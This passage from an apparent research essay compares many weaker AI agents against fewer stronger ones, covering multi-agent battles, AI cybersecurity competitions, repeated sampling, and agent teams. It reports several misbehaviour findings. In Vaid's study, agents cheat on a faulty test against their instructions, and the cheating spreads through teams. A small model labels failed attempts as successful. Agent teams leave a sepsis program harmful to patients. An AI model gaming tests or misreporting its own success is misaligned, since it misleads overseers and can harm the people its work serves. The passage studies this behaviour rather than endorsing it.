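Since the marines are identical, the whole edge has to come from how they are used. Successful agents all shoot at the same enemy, or fall back while firing so that the enemy can't reach them. A method described in *Hierarchical Strategies for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learned to win the hardest battles almost every time, including the one with 27 against 30. In another of those battles, six strong fighters face 24 weak ones and, according to *SMACv2* (2022), must block a narrow corridor to avoid being surrounded.

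The results show that handling alone can overcome a small disadvantage in numbers, but the opponent followed a fixed script, and the agents could practise against it for up to five million steps. *MARPO* (2025) uses a newer version, SMAC-Hard, in which opponents switch between strategies at random. Researchers still use these battles mainly to study cooperation, and many still match forces of nearly equal size. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), for example, again tests 5 marines against 6 and 10 against 11.

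### Attack and defense in computer security

Security competitions are closer to the conflicts people worry about, but so far they provide little evidence about quality against numbers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which each side had two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the other side's computer and one to protect its own. Twelve matches were draws, and only 3 of the other 11 were decided by one side capturing the files that prove a successful break-in.

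The defenders fixed a flaw in 54 percent of cases, and the attackers got in 28 percent of the time. But the defenders managed to fix a flaw, keep their services running and keep the attacker out in only 15 percent of cases. Whether defending gave an advantage therefore depended on what counted as success, as it did in the scoring of the Arab–Israeli battles. Because the two sides had equal models and equal numbers, these matches are evidence about the effect of attacking or defending, not about how large an edge an outnumbered force needs to win.

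*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports matches between different models, again with two agents on each side. GPT-5 won 40 percent of its matches, drew 40 percent and lost 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 won 20 percent, drew 50 percent and lost 30 percent. The better model had an advantage, but the matches lasted only 20 minutes, and longer ones might have turned many of the draws into wins. The company that ran the test also entered its own model, which finished between the other two.

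The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a competition in which 11 teams defended networks against human experts. Ten teams had eight students each, and Anthropic's team used up to 32 AI agents. The AI team came seventh. The students and the agents differed in speed and skill, and the defending teams never fought each other, so the result doesn't show that four AI agents are worth less than one student.

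*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) separates the effect of a model's quality from that of its tools. It compares 12 AI teams, each pairing one of three models with one of four sets of software tools. On average, teams solved 49 percent of the puzzles with the best model, 35 percent with the second and 15 percent with the weakest. The choice of tools made a large difference with the two better models and a much smaller one with the weakest. Biddle found a similar interaction between skill and weapons in the Gulf War. However, the AI teams faced no opponent trying to disrupt their work.

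A weaker model may sometimes be good enough to defend. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that a small model matched a frontier model's results in defense and detected an attacker ten times faster in one complex scenario. The paper argues for using AI defenders of this kind, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Can many weak attempts match one strong one?

A weak model can try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

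1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether repeated attempts by a weaker model could beat a single attempt by a stronger one at fixing real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43 percent. Five attempts by DeepSeek fixed 29.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in the same software, at about a fifth of the cost.

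The gains were still much smaller than the formula suggests, because the bugs varied in difficulty. The model could fix some easily and others almost never. If every bug had been equally hard, five attempts would have fixed 58 percent of them and 250 would have fixed practically all. At the extreme, a family of older models solved no problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each, and no realistic number of copies would make up for a gap that large.

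More attempts help only if someone can pick out the right one. Programmers can run tests on a bug fix, but a math word problem often comes with no such check. Brown and colleagues gave a small model up to 10,000 attempts at such problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the usual selection methods, such as taking the most common answer, picked a correct answer for 40.5 percent of problems at 100 attempts and only 41.4 percent at 10,000. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts just increase that answer's lead over the others.

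Suvarna and colleagues measured this problem with newer models. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 32 times on each command-line task and varied the selector that chose among the results.

| Attempts and selection | Success on easier tasks | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, chooses for itself | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 chooses | 64.6% | 44.0% |
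| Small model, 32 attempts, perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

The small model beat GLM-5.2's single attempt on the easier tasks if the best of its 32 attempts was always picked. It lost on both sets of tasks when it had to pick the attempt itself. On one task, only one of its 32 attempts succeeded, but it labeled 31 of them successful.

Tmax-9B, a somewhat better small model, scored 61.8 percent on the harder tasks with 32 attempts and a perfect choice among them, almost tying with a single attempt by GLM-5.2. In that one case, about 32 weak attempts were worth one strong one. But the stronger model can also make more attempts, and with 32 each on the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 reached 92 percent and Tmax-9B 84 percent.

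Other recent results vary with the task. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight quick attempts with one attempt by a model that reasons at length first. Their scores were within about 1.3 percentage points of each other on three coding tests, and the quick attempts won on one of them. With 50 attempts each, the reasoning model led on all three tests, by 1.3 to 12 points. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that in most of the remaining failures on its main test of software bugs, none of the attempts was correct, so better judging could not have helped.

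In all these tests, the problem doesn't change and a failed attempt has no penalty. In a real conflict, the other side could notice the failures and respond, which can greatly reduce the value of trying again, as calculated in the previous section. An attacker finds out right away whether a break-in has worked, while a defender can never be sure it has fixed every flaw. Repeated attempts may therefore help weak attackers more than weak defenders, but none of these experiments tested that.

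### What do agents lose by working in teams?

Unlike separate attempts, most large jobs need coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 setups, giving both the same total computing power. The teams' results ranged from 81 percent better than a single agent's to 70 percent worse. Teams did best at financial analysis, which they could divide into parts, and worst at planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

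Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This is partly because agents in a team use some of their limited computing power on messages, and each one sees only part of the problem. Agents working separately also amplified errors by a factor of 17, compared with about 4 when a coordinator checked their work. The 45 percent threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37 percent of the variation in results.

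Coordination would therefore use up some of an outnumbering side's advantage. However, Kim and colleagues held total computing power constant, so they did not test larger groups that also had more computing power. Their teams also had no enemy trying to disrupt them, and such an enemy could make coordination even harder.

Teams can also neglect a job that a single agent would do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch nearly all the cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

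A more capable model is not reliably better at teamwork. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams had the smallest loss, at 3 points.

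The main cause in the sepsis task seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams tested it less often and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving every agent a written safety specification worked best. A group of AI defenders might leave similar gaps between their areas of responsibility. But the comparison doesn't show that teams are less capable overall, because a program that misses more cases also costs less to run, and cost was the other goal.

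Bad habits can also spread through a large group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7 percent of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still cheated.

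Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Within a few rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings. Nobody cheated on the next problem.

This may be a weakness of numbers, since an enemy that could plant a bad example might affect many agents at once. But Vaid's agents had no enemy, and cheating on a test is very different from losing a fight. The networks were also made up of copies of one model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested only in smaller experiments, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. A group of different models might resist a bad example better.
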